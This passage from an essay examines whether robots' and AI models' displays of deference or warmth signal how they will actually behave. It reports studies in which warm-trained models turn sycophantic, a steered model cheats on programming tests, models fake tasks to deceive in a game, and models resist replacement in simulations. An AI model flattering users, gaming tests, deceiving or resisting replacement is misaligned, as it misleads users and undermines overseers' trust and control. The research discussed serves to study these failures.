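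If the effect on liking is real, it gives companies a motive to make female avatars meek. In its 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could*, UNESCO argued that voice assistants with female voices and an obliging manner, even in response to abuse, reinforce the idea that women are there to serve. The title comes from a reply that Apple's assistant, Siri, used to give when a user called it a sexist name.

By the time the report came out, Apple had changed Siri's reply to insults to a flat statement that it did not know how to respond. In 2021 Apple stopped defaulting to a female voice in English and began asking new users to choose a voice. Neither change settles how deferential an assistant should be when it isn't being insulted.

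UNESCO's criticism would apply even to an honest display. A child who grows up giving orders to a female-voiced assistant that sounds obliging and always obeys may still learn something about how to speak to women. Making the signal more reliable would not change that, but offering a choice of voices or a more neutral manner might. Wessler and colleagues see a similar dilemma for designers, who may get better ratings for avatars that fit a stereotype but could help weaken it with avatars that do not.

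### Bowing, politeness and culture

Most of these experiments took place in Europe, Canada or Israel, and none of them compared cultures. Kantharaju and colleagues recruited people from North America, Europe and Asia, but did not report whether they responded differently to authority. This is a serious gap, because cultures differ in *power distance*, the extent to which people accept that power is unequal. People who expect open displays of respect for rank would probably respond differently to a commanding or humble robot than people who don't. But research on culture and nonverbal behaviour has often asked people what they believe they should do, which may not match what they do.

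Evidence on polite speech is also limited. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites studies in which a playful or factual tone made no significant difference to a robot's persuasiveness, and one in which people complied more when the robot's tone suited the seriousness of the task. Faber and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot collected more donations when its gaze and facial expressions followed human social norms. Good manners may therefore help, but a suitable tone need not be deferential, since a firm voice may be appropriate for telling people to leave a burning building.

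Culture probably matters more for the bow than for any other display. People in Japan bow to greet, thank and apologise, often to equals, so a bow need not mean that someone is about to obey. A Japanese owner might take the home robot's lowered head as ordinary courtesy and keep watching its arm. An owner who rarely sees anyone bow might take it as a sign that the robot will obey, and look away sooner. The second owner would then overtrust the robot more, even though both robots ran the same software and were equally likely to stop.

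## Is there a disposition behind the display in current AI systems?

So far, the home robot's bow has come from a script that has no connection to whether its arm stops. When a language model supplies a machine's words, and sometimes its gestures, manner and conduct may be connected, because developers train both in the same network, often on the same examples. A soft voice might then be evidence of how the machine will behave, though not necessarily that it will behave well.

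A display can accompany the tendency it suggests, accompany the opposite tendency, or be unrelated to either. *PAMoR* (2026), which describes motion software for humanoid robots, gives an example of an unrelated display. The software makes a real robot perform the same action in a style anywhere from sad to happy, with an open, expanded posture for positive moods and a contracted one for negative moods. Since the action is the same, an onlooker learns nothing about it from the posture.

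A display of deference is more misleading when it tends to come before disobedience than when it is unrelated to what the robot does. Suppose the home robot still obeys 70 percent of commands to stop, but bows at 60 percent of the commands it will obey and 90 percent of those it will ignore. The chance that it will stop is then about 61 percent if it bows and about 90 percent if it doesn't. An owner who knew this would be readier to intervene when the robot bowed.

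### Warm models and wrong answers

The best-known evidence that an AI's manner can mislead comes from text alone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether a model can become warmer without changing in other ways. The final version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

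The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed another model to make the replies warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five finished language models, training them a little further on the warm replies. Finally, they tested the original and warm versions on questions with checkable answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

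On plain questions, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model. When the user stated a false belief, the warm versions' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The warm versions were therefore least reliable for people who were sad or mistaken, and these may also be the people most drawn to a warm manner.

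To check whether fine-tuning itself was to blame, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These versions did about as well as the originals, or better. The warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up the human habit of softening the truth to keep a relationship pleasant, which is common in the text they learn from.

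Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They trained three open models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, either rewriting the replies warmly or leaving their tone unchanged. Training on the unchanged replies harmed the models about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, lost nine points on a test of common misconceptions with both versions. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long chats in training and short factual questions in testing.

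The two sets of results are hard to reconcile fully. If retraining alone did the damage, the cold versions should have been damaged too. But Ibrahim and colleagues tested cold versions only of larger models, while Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and included some much smaller models, which may be easier to damage.

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth does affect honesty under pressure. They built a smaller training set that matched the skills in their tests. In one version every reply was warm, and in the other the tone suited the task: direct for mathematics, firm with users who wanted agreement, and warm for emotional support. They then tested the models with MASK, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it otherwise gives. Models trained on the uniformly warm version lost 23, 9 and 13 points, while those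 trained on the varied version lost 8, gained 20 and lost 6. The varied version also contained examples of standing firm, which probably explains part of the difference.

Researchers also disagree about whether warmth training makes models less safe. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models easier to talk into harmful output. They suspected that the training data was the cause, and tried pairing warm, calming replies with disagreeable users to give the models examples of kindness without compliance.

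Together, these studies suggest that warmth training often comes with worse conduct but probably doesn't have to. A company can train on examples in which a kind reply also contradicts the user. But someone who talks to the finished product hears only the kindness and can't tell which examples the company used.

### How often current models give in

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user more than the evidence supports. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, measured it in eight current models. Another language model played the user, sending five messages and adapting its pressure to the replies. In their example, a team lead wants the assistant to agree that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, although nothing is known about the colleague's motive. A good reply can acknowledge the team lead's frustration and still say that intent is unproven, so Pulipaka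 and colleagues scored the two separately.

Under ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26 percent (Grok 4.6) to 64 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the relevant conversations. Almost all the failures came after the first reply, as the user kept pushing. These rates overstate how often models give in during everyday use, because the researchers designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy and, where they could, kept the version in which a test model had already given in.

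A model's coldness was a poor guide to its honesty. Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic model and also the coldest, failing to respond properly to the user's feelings in 26 percent of the conversations that tested this. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate was 27 percent, only about one percentage point higher than Grok's, yet it failed to respond properly to feelings less than 1 percent of the time.

| Gemini 3.8 Flash's instructions | Sycophantic | Failed to respond properly to feelings |
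| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Be accurate and suitably warm | 24.9% | Under 2% |

The instructions in the table greatly changed both the manner and the conduct of the same model. The researchers tuned the combined instructions against their own scoring rules, so the last row shows roughly the best result to expect from instructions of this kind. Users usually don't see such instructions, and a company could rewrite them overnight. An avatar with the same face and voice might then give in to its users far more often.

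### Agreeing is different from accepting correction

A machine that always agrees can look like one that accepts correction, since both change their answers when someone objects. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated the two by varying what the objection contained. When a model had answered correctly, they suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it had answered wrongly, they gave it a note with evidence for the right answer. A well-behaved model should keep its answer when the objection comes without evidence and change it when given the note.

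| Model | Dropped a correct answer under pressure | Fixed a wrong answer given evidence | Fixed it when the evidence came as the user's opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave up right answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones. All four models also made less use of the same evidence when it began with "I think", so a model that gives in to users may still give little weight to the facts they provide.

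Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure, which often also made them less likely to accept valid evidence. On a fact-checking task, the trained Llama-3.1-8B gave up correct answers 33 points less often, but it also accepted valid evidence about 50 points less often. Many of the same components inside the models contributed to both behaviours, which may be why training one affected the other.

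Larger models and better methods may avoid this. None of the eight models in *FIGS* failed the rule about changing position in response to good evidence, even under the strict accuracy instructions. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) had models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero in six models without making them ignore real evidence. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped less and sometimes backfired.

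A home robot should check its owner's claim that a glass is made of plastic before dropping it, but it should need no evidence to obey the command "stop". The command makes no claim about the world, and the owner has the right to decide what happens to the papers. A sycophantic robot might agree warmly that it ought to stop and then carry on, or stop for the owner and start again as soon as a visiting child asked it to. A robot that argued about the glass might still stop at once. None of these sycophancy scores therefore predicts how a machine will respond to being stopped. In its review of related work, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments that found models resisting replacement in simulated workplaces.

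### What an internal state can show

Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for the causes of manner inside one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers. The researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the numbers for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all of them. This gave them a pattern, or *vector*, for each emotion, such as "loving", "desperate" or "calm". They could then measure how strongly each vector was active in a new conversation, and *steer* the model by adding a vector to its internal activity, or subtracting it, to see what changed.

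The "loving" vector was most active in the parts of replies that went along with a user's unlikely claims. In one test, a user wrote that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the idea. With "loving" turned up, it wrote about extraordinary intuition and ended with a yellow heart emoji. Turning the vector down made the model less sycophantic in general, but harsher.

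The same internal state made the model's words more affectionate and made it less willing to contradict the user. Its affectionate manner, unlike the home robot's scripted bow, therefore had a cause that also affected its conduct. But the state changed that conduct for the worse, because someone who fears their own paintings is better served by the doubtful reply.

An internal state can also change what a model does without changing its tone. The researchers gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, and counted how often it cheated. The rate rose from about 5 percent when they steered strongly against the "desperate" vector to about 70 percent when they steered strongly towards it. In one example of a desperate run, the text showed no clear sign of desperation. Suppressing "calm" also increased cheating, but it left visible traces, such as words in capitals,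 that would have warned someone reading the model's tone.

Research on *personas*, the characters that models play, suggests something similar. Sofroniew and colleagues cite Lu and others, who found that a model's default assistant character blends character types from its original training text. They also cite studies that found internal directions for traits such as sycophancy. If a character's manner and conduct are learned together, a developer who asks for a sweeter assistant may also get other habits of sweet characters.

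As with the thermostat, researchers can measure an internal state, change it and watch behaviour respond without settling whether the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues call such states "functional emotions" and say explicitly that they do not imply experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even the functional label is only partly justified. The vectors change what the model writes, but in animals emotion also reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, and the paper finds no such reorganisation in Claude.

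The vectors are also limited evidence of a disposition. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the same vector responds to the feelings of the user, a fictional character or the assistant. A high reading for "loving" may only mean that the user has mentioned a wedding anniversary. The large changes in conduct came from artificial steering, so they show that the states can affect behaviour but not how much they do in ordinary use.

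### Putting a model's state on a robot's face

At least one study, *Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), has linked a small language model's measured internal state to a physical robot face with 29 motors. Most earlier systems waited for the model to finish its reply, attached a label such as "happy", and played a matching expression. *Emo-H2A* instead read the model's state at every *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step.

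They measured *valence* (how pleasant), *arousal* (how excited) and dominance. To find the direction for valence, they took 50 very pleasant and 50 very unpleasant words from a dictionary of human ratings, averaged the numbers the model uses to produce each group, and subtracted one average from the other. At each token, the valence score is

score = s × (v · h) + b,

where v is that direction, h is the model's current internal state, and s and b are constants that put the result on a scale from −1 to 1. The product v · h is larger the more closely the state lines up with the direction. The software then blends seven basic expressions to match the valence and arousal scores.

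When the valence score shifted during a reply, the face moved in the matching direction 87.5 percent of the time. A face that held a single expression throughout did no better than chance. The face first moved after about one second, compared with about ten seconds for the quickest label-based system. The scores also took context into account, with the same cheerful words scoring about 0.2 lower when the surrounding sentence made them sarcastic.

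The resulting face is an honest signal of something narrow, the emotional tone of the model's words. Nobody tested whether it predicts what the model will do. If the home robot used this method and its language model produced "Of course, I'll stop", the face would look pleasant whether or not the planner had cancelled the task. Liu and colleagues also used a very small model, and the 20 people who judged the face saw silent videos.

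For deference, the most interesting measurement is the dominance score, which the software calculated at every token. Liu and colleagues did not use it to control the robot's face, partly because people traditionally show dominance through posture. Of the three scores, dominance also agreed least with human ratings in all six models they checked. No study described here has used such a score to control a body's posture or a voice.

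*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) covers more of the body, but its evidence about internal states is weaker. In its simulated crowds, language-model agents chose faces, gestures, vocal sounds and movements. The choice of face accounted for 65 percent of the variation in arousal, with fearful faces at the high end and smiles much lower. But the arousal figures came from the agents' own appraisals of their situation, not from measurements inside the model, so the match shows only that the agents chose faces consistent with their appraisals.

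### Acting innocent in Minecraft

A language model can also use movement to mislead. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of the party game Among Us inside the video game Minecraft. Two of the eight players were secretly imposters, who tried to kill the six crewmates without being caught. The crewmates completed small tasks. Players could not talk while moving around, but when someone found a body or called a meeting, they argued about who was guilty and voted to eject a suspect.

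The first experiment had 192 matches. The researchers listed 23 kinds of deceptive act and used another language model to find them in the records. They first checked that the model's labels agreed with human labels nearly as well as two humans agreed with each other. Each imposter also attached a private note to its main actions stating what it was trying to do, which gave the researchers evidence of its purpose.

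Imposters most often deceived by pretending to do a mission (2,194 times). They also fled after killing someone (352 times) and walked away from bodies without reporting them (187 times). In meetings they invented alibis and accused others. Imposters tended to win when they fled or left bodies unreported more often, though this is partly built into the game, because a player must kill someone before fleeing the killing. Half of the imposter set-ups gave only the rules and the role, without suggesting tactics, so the models did not depend on worked examples of how to deceive.

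Much like a false bow, a faked mission is an innocent-looking movement with another purpose. In a second experiment with twelve models, the three best imposters faked missions an average of 12.6 times per match, and the three worst only 1.9 times. Verbal lies separated the two groups much less clearly, though six models are too few to establish a general rule. Checking only what these models said would have missed much of the deception.

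It is harder to tell from the game whether the models have a disposition to deceive. The researchers assigned the imposter role, and the rules reward hiding it, so a model that deceived the others was also following instructions. Models that played well as imposters tended to play well as crewmates too (r = .71), which looks more like general skill than a disposition to deceive. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the acts they counted may just be good play. The imposters also needed help that a real robot would not get. With only their own first-person view, they killed nobody in ten matches, so the main experiments gave every player a full map.

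The game therefore shows that instructions are enough to make an AI system fake obedience. It gives no reason to think that a home robot would do so on its own initiative. But a company that told its robot both to keep customers happy and to finish every task would be giving it a milder version of the same conflict.

### Robots whose manner changes

A disposition has to be stable, but the character of a robot that runs on a language model may not be. Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, trace part of the problem to the *prompt*, the written instructions that set up the model. They reviewed ten recent studies of such robots and found that nine prompts gave the robot an identity and six gave it a task, but none described what its body could sense or do. If a prompt describes a humble helper but leaves out its arm, the model will produce humble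 talk about the arm without any information about what the arm can do.

Ashok and colleagues also asked 27 experts, in three groups, how a robot could keep a recognisable character over time. The experts thought this depended more on memory across meetings than on the style of the prompt, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. They also doubted that people can reliably read a robot's personality, and one group wrote that "subtle cues are often missed". These are informed opinions from group discussions, and nobody measured how often a robot's character shifted or whether its obedience shifted too.

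Drift of this kind would undermine an owner's best defence, the robot's record of stopping. That record applies only to a particular model with particular instructions. If the company replaces either one but keeps the same voice and lowered head, the owner has no way to know that the record should start again.

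## Is a display deceptive if nothing lies behind it?

Some philosophers argue that a social robot that looks caring or humble but cares about nobody deceives the people around it, even if its character never drifts. Others reply that such a display is no more a lie than a puppet's wave, or that people also have only displays to judge one another by. The debate has mostly concerned affection, especially in robots for older people and children, so some of its arguments need adjusting before they apply to a show of deference such as a bow.

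### The charge

Robert and Linda Sparrow made the best-known case that such displays are deceptive in a 2006 article on robots in aged care. They argued that when people feel loved or looked after by a robot, it is usually because they believe it has properties it lacks. Their happiness then rests on a delusion, and the Sparrows concluded that giving people robots to make them feel this way harms them. According to *Friends are not “electric” (characters)* (Coggins, 2025), they also thought it wrong for others to humour the mistaken person, because that means taking part in a lie.

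Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to such machines, objects that the relationship is one-sided. A robot that laughs or shows concern suggests that it and the user care about each other, when only the user does. She allows that simulated thinking might be real thinking, but insists that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". Noel and Amanda Sharkey worry that someone who thinks a robot can love may expect it to protect the people it loves, and may let it take over care that only humans should give.

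Only the Sharkeys' worry depends on what the robot does later. If the home robot stopped every time it bowed, its owner's papers would be safe, but the Sparrows and Turkle could still object that the bow made the owner feel respected when the robot has no respect for anyone.

### Three claims in one

In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh divides the charge of deception into three claims and doubts all of them: that emotional robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not.

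He rejects the claim about intent because intending requires consciousness, which he thinks current robots lack. A critic could apply the claim to designers instead. He replies that designers usually want people to communicate naturally with the robot, and that deceiving people is sometimes harmless. For example, nobody objects to children's films in which bears talk. He sees a moral problem when an institution uses a robot to reduce older people's contact with humans, but says this has little to do with what the robot intends.

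Calling a display deceptive only when the company intended to deceive lets companies off too easily. A company may know from its own tests that owners interpret a robot's bow as a promise to stop, and still sell the robot when the bow has no connection to whether its arm stops. The company may not have set out to deceive anyone, but it profits from a belief it knows is false.

A robot's emotions could be called unreal because they did not arise in a living body. Coeckelbergh agrees but doubts that this matters, since people happily respond to artificial characters in films and games. A robot's emotions could also be called unreal because they express no inner self. He answers that humans may not have such a self either. Buddhist, Taoist and Confucian thinkers have not assumed that one exists, and the demand that people show their true feelings is a fairly recent, Romantic idea.

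The comparison with films is weaker than it looks. A cinema audience knows that the bear is animated, whereas the people the Sparrows worried about may be less sure what they are dealing with. Unlike the audience, they also depend on the robot for care, such as help getting out of bed.

The claim about pretending assumes a sharp distinction between what a thing is and how it appears. The Sparrows rely on this distinction when they write, "We have a duty to see the world as it is." Coeckelbergh follows Heidegger and other phenomenologists, who hold that people only encounter things as they appear in some setting. A robot appears as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to call one truer than the other. He also finds it paternalistic for experts to tell contented owners that their experience is an illusion.

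Even if this reply works for affection, it is weak for deference. The home robot either clears the papers away or leaves them on the table, regardless of how it appears to anyone. Whether it has an inner self also does not matter to an owner who wants it to stop.

Coeckelbergh suggests judging an emotional response by whether it is appropriate to its social setting, rather than whether it is authentic. People and robots would have to learn what is appropriate case by case. A bow followed by disobedience would be inappropriate in almost any kitchen. Although he has doubts about the charge of deception, he advises designers who want people to trust their robots today to avoid displays that provoke that charge.

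### A definition that does not need intent

John Danaher wanted a definition of deception that does not assume intentions or beliefs, since it is disputed whether robots have them. His *Robot Betrayal* (2020) builds on Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell's account of deception in robot speech. In their view, every conversation has norms, usually including truthfulness, and a speaker deceives by breaking them for an ulterior purpose. Even a true statement can deceive if the speaker uses it as a distraction. But someone who tells a friend that a poem must have taken a lot of work may stay within the norms, because friends expect some tact.

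Danaher extended this account to appearance and movement. By his definition, a robot deceives when

- it uses a signal, such as a statement or a human-like gesture;
- it does so in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, most often because the signal is false or misleading; and
- this serves an ulterior end, which may belong to the robot or to somebody else.

The home robot's bow is a signal, and where people take a bow after "stop" as agreement, the robot violates their expectations if it carries on. Whether it deceives them depends on whether the bow serves an ulterior end. If a loose cable kept the command from reaching the planner, the robot merely malfunctioned. If the company left the bow unconnected because it makes the product seem obedient, the bow meets all three conditions for deception. If the company triggers the bow early only so that owners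 get a quick reaction, the definition does not settle whether that convenience counts as an ulterior end.

Danaher recommends asking whose purposes a robot's signals really serve. He names this question after Cyrano de Bergerac, the character who writes love letters on behalf of a better-looking man.

He also sorts robotic deception by what the signal is about.

| Type | What the signal misrepresents | Example with the home robot |
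| --- | --- | --- |
| External-state deception | Something in the world outside the robot | It says the papers are in a drawer after throwing them away |
| Superficial-state deception | A capacity or inner state that the robot lacks | It bows as if ready to give way, but has no tendency to do so |
| Hidden-state deception | A capacity or inner state that the robot has and the signal conceals | It turns its eyes away and goes on recording |

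Danaher thinks external-state deception raises no special problem, because the rules that apply to a lying person can apply to a lying robot. He regards hidden-state deception as the most serious type and complains that critics often confuse it with the superficial type. A robot can engage in one of these two types without the other. A robot with painted eyes seems to see when it cannot, which is superficial deception, while a robot that looks away may still be filming, which is hidden-state deception.

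A false bow can belong to both types. If the planner has not yet selected an action, the bow suggests that the robot is ready to yield when it isn't. If the planner has already set the arm to carry on, the bow gives the same false impression and also hides the robot's actual state.

### Behaviour as evidence of feeling

Danaher's most disputed claim is that superficial-state deception is usually not deception at all. He bases it on a view he calls *ethical behaviourism*, and the argument has four steps:

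1. Nobody can directly observe another's inner states. Danaher knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she has to go by what he does.
2. People therefore judge one another's feelings by behaviour, and they are right to doubt a feeling that someone's behaviour contradicts.
3. Other evidence, such as what a creature is made of, does not outweigh behaviour that is consistent and complete.
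4. So if a robot consistently behaves as if it has a feeling, people are justified in treating the feeling as real, and the display does not deceive them merely because it comes from a robot.

The third step is the most open to question. Many people would say that a whimpering dog feels something and a whimpering robot does not, because the dog is alive and has a brain. Danaher answers that favouring living tissue is only a bias towards biology. If what matters is how a brain works, a machine could have something equivalent. He also points to people who lack much of the usual brain tissue yet behave much like anyone else, and whose feelings nobody treats as fake. He finds it hard to see why anyone should start doubting those feelings if such a person turned out to have no brain tissue at all.

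Danaher's claim is about evidence, and he takes no position on what feelings ultimately are. He accepts that a robot's behaviour can give a false impression. Someone who wonders whether a robot can see should check whether its gaze follows people around the room and whether it can describe their clothes. A robot that sometimes shows affection and sometimes harms its user's interests is inconsistent and may be a false friend, while one that shows affection but does little else that friends do is only incomplete.

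A critic can reply with Donath's point that copying a display does not copy its usual cause. If engineers gave a robot tears because people respond to them, that explains its crying as well as sadness would. More behaviour of the same kind would not help us choose between the two explanations.

Danaher also argues that when people are unsure whether they owe a creature anything, they should risk including too many creatures rather than too few. This is a reason to be kind to a whimpering robot but not to trust it, because someone deciding whether to rely on a machine is usually safer assuming less about it.

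### Testing the argument on deference and warmth

Ethical behaviourism applies more easily to deference than to affection, because a tendency to stop on command consists entirely of behaviour. If the home robot bows and stops every time, it has everything the bow suggested. If it bows but its arm keeps moving, the bow misrepresents what the robot does, and by Danaher's own standard it is deceptive if it serves an ulterior end. His argument therefore doesn't excuse a company that sells a robot with a deceptive bow.

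He does not say how much behaviour an owner needs to see. Suppose again that the robot obeys 70 percent of commands to stop, and that each response is independent of the last. The chance that it obeys the first five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so roughly one owner in six would see it obey all five. A good record also covers only the situations that have come up. A robot that has always left papers alone may behave differently when its owner tries to shut it down halfway through a task.

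A display of warmth can be a claim about how a machine behaves or about what it feels. The claim about behavior can be tested, for example by checking whether an avatar that sells phone contracts in a kind voice mentions the cheaper contract. The warm language models that made more mistakes with sad users failed a similar test, although a user would have had to know the right answer to notice.

If warmth means feeling, a robot's behavior cannot settle the dispute between Turkle and Danaher. Turkle would not accept years of kind acts as proof that a robot feels anything, and Danaher would ask what better proof she has that people do. Users probably differ in whether they take warmth to mean feeling or kind treatment. A patient who likes a care robot's gentle voice may only be hoping for gentle handling, while someone who says that the robot loves them means that it feels something.

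### Looking inside the machine

Danaher's argument starts from the fact that people cannot look into one another's minds. Engineers, however, can look inside a machine. They could read the home robot's program, find that the word "stop" triggers the bow without involving the planner, and know before any trial that the bow predicts nothing. Language models are harder to read, but measurements like those Sofroniew and colleagues took from Claude might warn of cheating that the model's tone does not reveal.

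Danaher's replies about brains do not fully answer this point. The person with little brain tissue has already behaved normally all their life, so a scan adds nothing. Internal evidence is most useful when we have not yet seen all the relevant behaviour, as with a new robot or an emergency that has not happened yet.

He could answer that an internal reading is evidence of a disposition only because researchers have checked it against behaviour, as Sofroniew and colleagues did. He would be right, so behaviour remains the final test of whether a robot defers. But it doesn't follow that behaviour is the best evidence available on a robot's first day in the kitchen.

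Inspecting a machine's internal states helps less in telling whether it feels anything. Nobody has established which of those states, if any, come with experience, so there is nothing to check the readings against.

A robot's owner sees only the bow, but the company can read the program. An owner may be reasonable to trust a new robot's bow even if the company is deceiving them. Ethical behaviourism is about what people are justified in believing from the behaviour they can see, so it doesn't excuse a company that can see more.

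### Displays that help people and robots coordinate

Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel (2018), whose argument Danaher summarises, see emotions as a way for two parties to adjust to each other. They therefore judge a display by how well it helps the parties do that, and reject the assumption of critics such as Turkle that an honest display must match an inner state. Damiano and Dumouchel also argue that people respond to expressions without first working out what the other party feels, and write that "applied anthropomorphism does not require any false beliefs." Nass's experiments support this last point, since his participants were polite to computers they knew to be computers.

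But a display can mislead someone who forms no belief about a robot's feelings. An owner who sees the robot bow and turns back to the stove may not have thought about humility, but still loses the papers. This bow fails Damiano and Dumouchel's own test, because the owner and the robot end up working against each other.

Their test is harder to apply to displays that make an interaction go smoothly but leave one party worse off. A sales avatar's sympathetic nods might lead to a quick, pleasant conversation and a contract that the customer did not need. Danaher notes that, on their view, some displays can still be deceptive, such as clearly false ones. Unlike them, he thinks claims about a robot's mental states can be correct or incorrect, not only useful.

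Kerstin Fischer, in *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors* (2019), makes a more practical case. When people work together, they constantly let each other know what they have heard, understood and accepted, mostly without saying so. In English, for example, listeners use "mm" with a falling pitch to show that they have understood and do not need to hear more. Putting that into a sentence would interrupt the conversation.

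One of Fischer's experiments shows that it can backfire when a robot says it has understood. Participants taught a robotic wheelchair the names of places in an apartment for people with disabilities. When someone steered it to the refrigerator and said the name, one version asked only whether this was where the person wanted to be to open the refrigerator. The other version first said, "I understood fridge." Participants heard only one to three of these confirmations in 20 to 30 minutes, yet they took that version to an average of 6 places, compared with 10 for the other, and finished earlier. Fischer's explanation is that when a robot announces it has understood, people suspect that it often doesn't.

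She thinks some displays of emotion are necessary for similar reasons. People expect sympathy with bad news, and in another study, participants rated a robot as less friendly, warm and polite when it gave bad news without sympathy. But if a robot drives around looking happy or sad when it has no such state, and the display serves no purpose in the collaboration, she calls the signal "misleading at best, if not manipulative". She also agrees with the philosopher Andreas Matthias that robots should explain what they are and what their signals mean when users ask.

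A useful signal can still be dishonest, though most of the uses Fischer describes depend on honesty. For example, an "mm" from a listener who has heard nothing is worse than silence. Her argument supports having the home robot show immediately that it has heard a command, perhaps with a short nod. The nod would be accurate as soon as the speech recogniser returned the word. A bow that people read as agreement could be inaccurate at that point, because the planner may not yet have accepted the command.

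### Robots as puppets

Fischer regards deception as an empirical question that depends on what people believe about robots. She and the psychologist Herbert Clark later developed an account in which most people are not deceived. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) argue that people treat robots much as they treat puppets and ventriloquists' dummies.

A visitor to Michelangelo's *David* can think of it as a block of marble, a statue or a young man about to fight Goliath, and can switch between these without confusion. Clark and Fischer think people do the same with a robot such as Honda's Asimo. In their view, people are aware of the machine, see that it represents a character, and play along with that character.

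Some of their evidence comes from how quickly people switch between treating a robot as a character and treating it as a machine. In one recording, an armless serving robot said "Cheers!" to a Danish woman, who raised her glass and answered in English. She then spoke Danish to her companions while still looking at the robot, which would have been very rude if the robot were a person. In another study, 90 young people aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60 percent said it had feelings and 89 percent said a person could sell it. Both answers make sense if the feelings belong to the character and people would be selling only the machine. Owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo wrote online about how much they cared for it, yet three-quarters of their postings also used words such as "battery", "computer" or "toy".

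People don't always return a robot's greeting. Almost all of Robovie's visitors did, but 78 percent of people did so for a robot in a Danish concert hall, and only 40 percent for a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory.

Under this account, someone is still responsible for what a robot does. Clark and Fischer compare most social robots to employees, who act on somebody else's authority. If Asimo dented a car, the car's owner would seek damages from the people responsible for Asimo, not from the character.

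It also has a limit, which Clark and Fischer themselves point out. An actor playing Hamlet kills nobody with his sword, but when Asimo kicks a ball, a real ball moves. The owner of the home robot may enjoy its humble character as a kind of theatre and still need to know what its arm is about to do with real papers. Pretending together can make the robot's shame or modesty harmless, but not a false indication that the arm will stop.

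The journal published the article with commentaries, several of which questioned whether people really think of robots in this way. Eng, Chi and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, compare robots to the actors in a haunted house. Visitors know the werewolves are not real, but knowing this helps little when one is chasing them down a dark corridor. In one experiment they cite, researchers asked participants to switch off a robotic cat and told them this would erase its memories and personality. The cat pleaded with them, and some participants bargained or apologised. One said, "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!" In another, people gave in to social pressure from a robot that misjudged the length of a line.

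Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, reply that real emotions are compatible with pretence, since people also cry at films. They add that anyone who says people "see" a robot "as" a real agent has admitted that it is not one. The Sparrows would agree, but their complaint was that people mistake robots for something they are not, so this second point does not answer the charge of deception. Giving in to a robot about the length of a line also differs from crying at a film, because the robot has changed what people say about the real world.

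The comparison with puppets may suit some users better than others. A puppeteer is often visible, but a robot's controls are hidden. Clark and Fischer accept that some people may not know who is behind a robot, and they say that nobody yet knows what children of different ages understand about robots. The users who most need protection may therefore be the least likely to see a robot as a depiction.

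### Finding out whether people are misled

Asking people what they believe may not settle the matter. In *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, Rueben (2023) argues that many people may be unable to report how they think about a robot. They may never have considered it before a researcher asks. The question "Does Robovie have feelings?" could be about the machine or the character, and some participants may answer as if they were still playing along. People talking with a robot also have to respond quickly, which leaves little time to reflect on what it is.

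In the Robovie interviews, 14 percent of participants said the robot was a living being, 48 percent said it was not, and 38 percent would not commit themselves. One participant said, "he's half living, half not". Clark and Fischer respond that people can stay absorbed in a depiction without effort, as readers do in a novel. Even if they can, it does not follow that they can describe their state of mind accurately afterwards. Rueben's point weakens interview evidence on both sides, including reports that seem to show people taking robots for living things.

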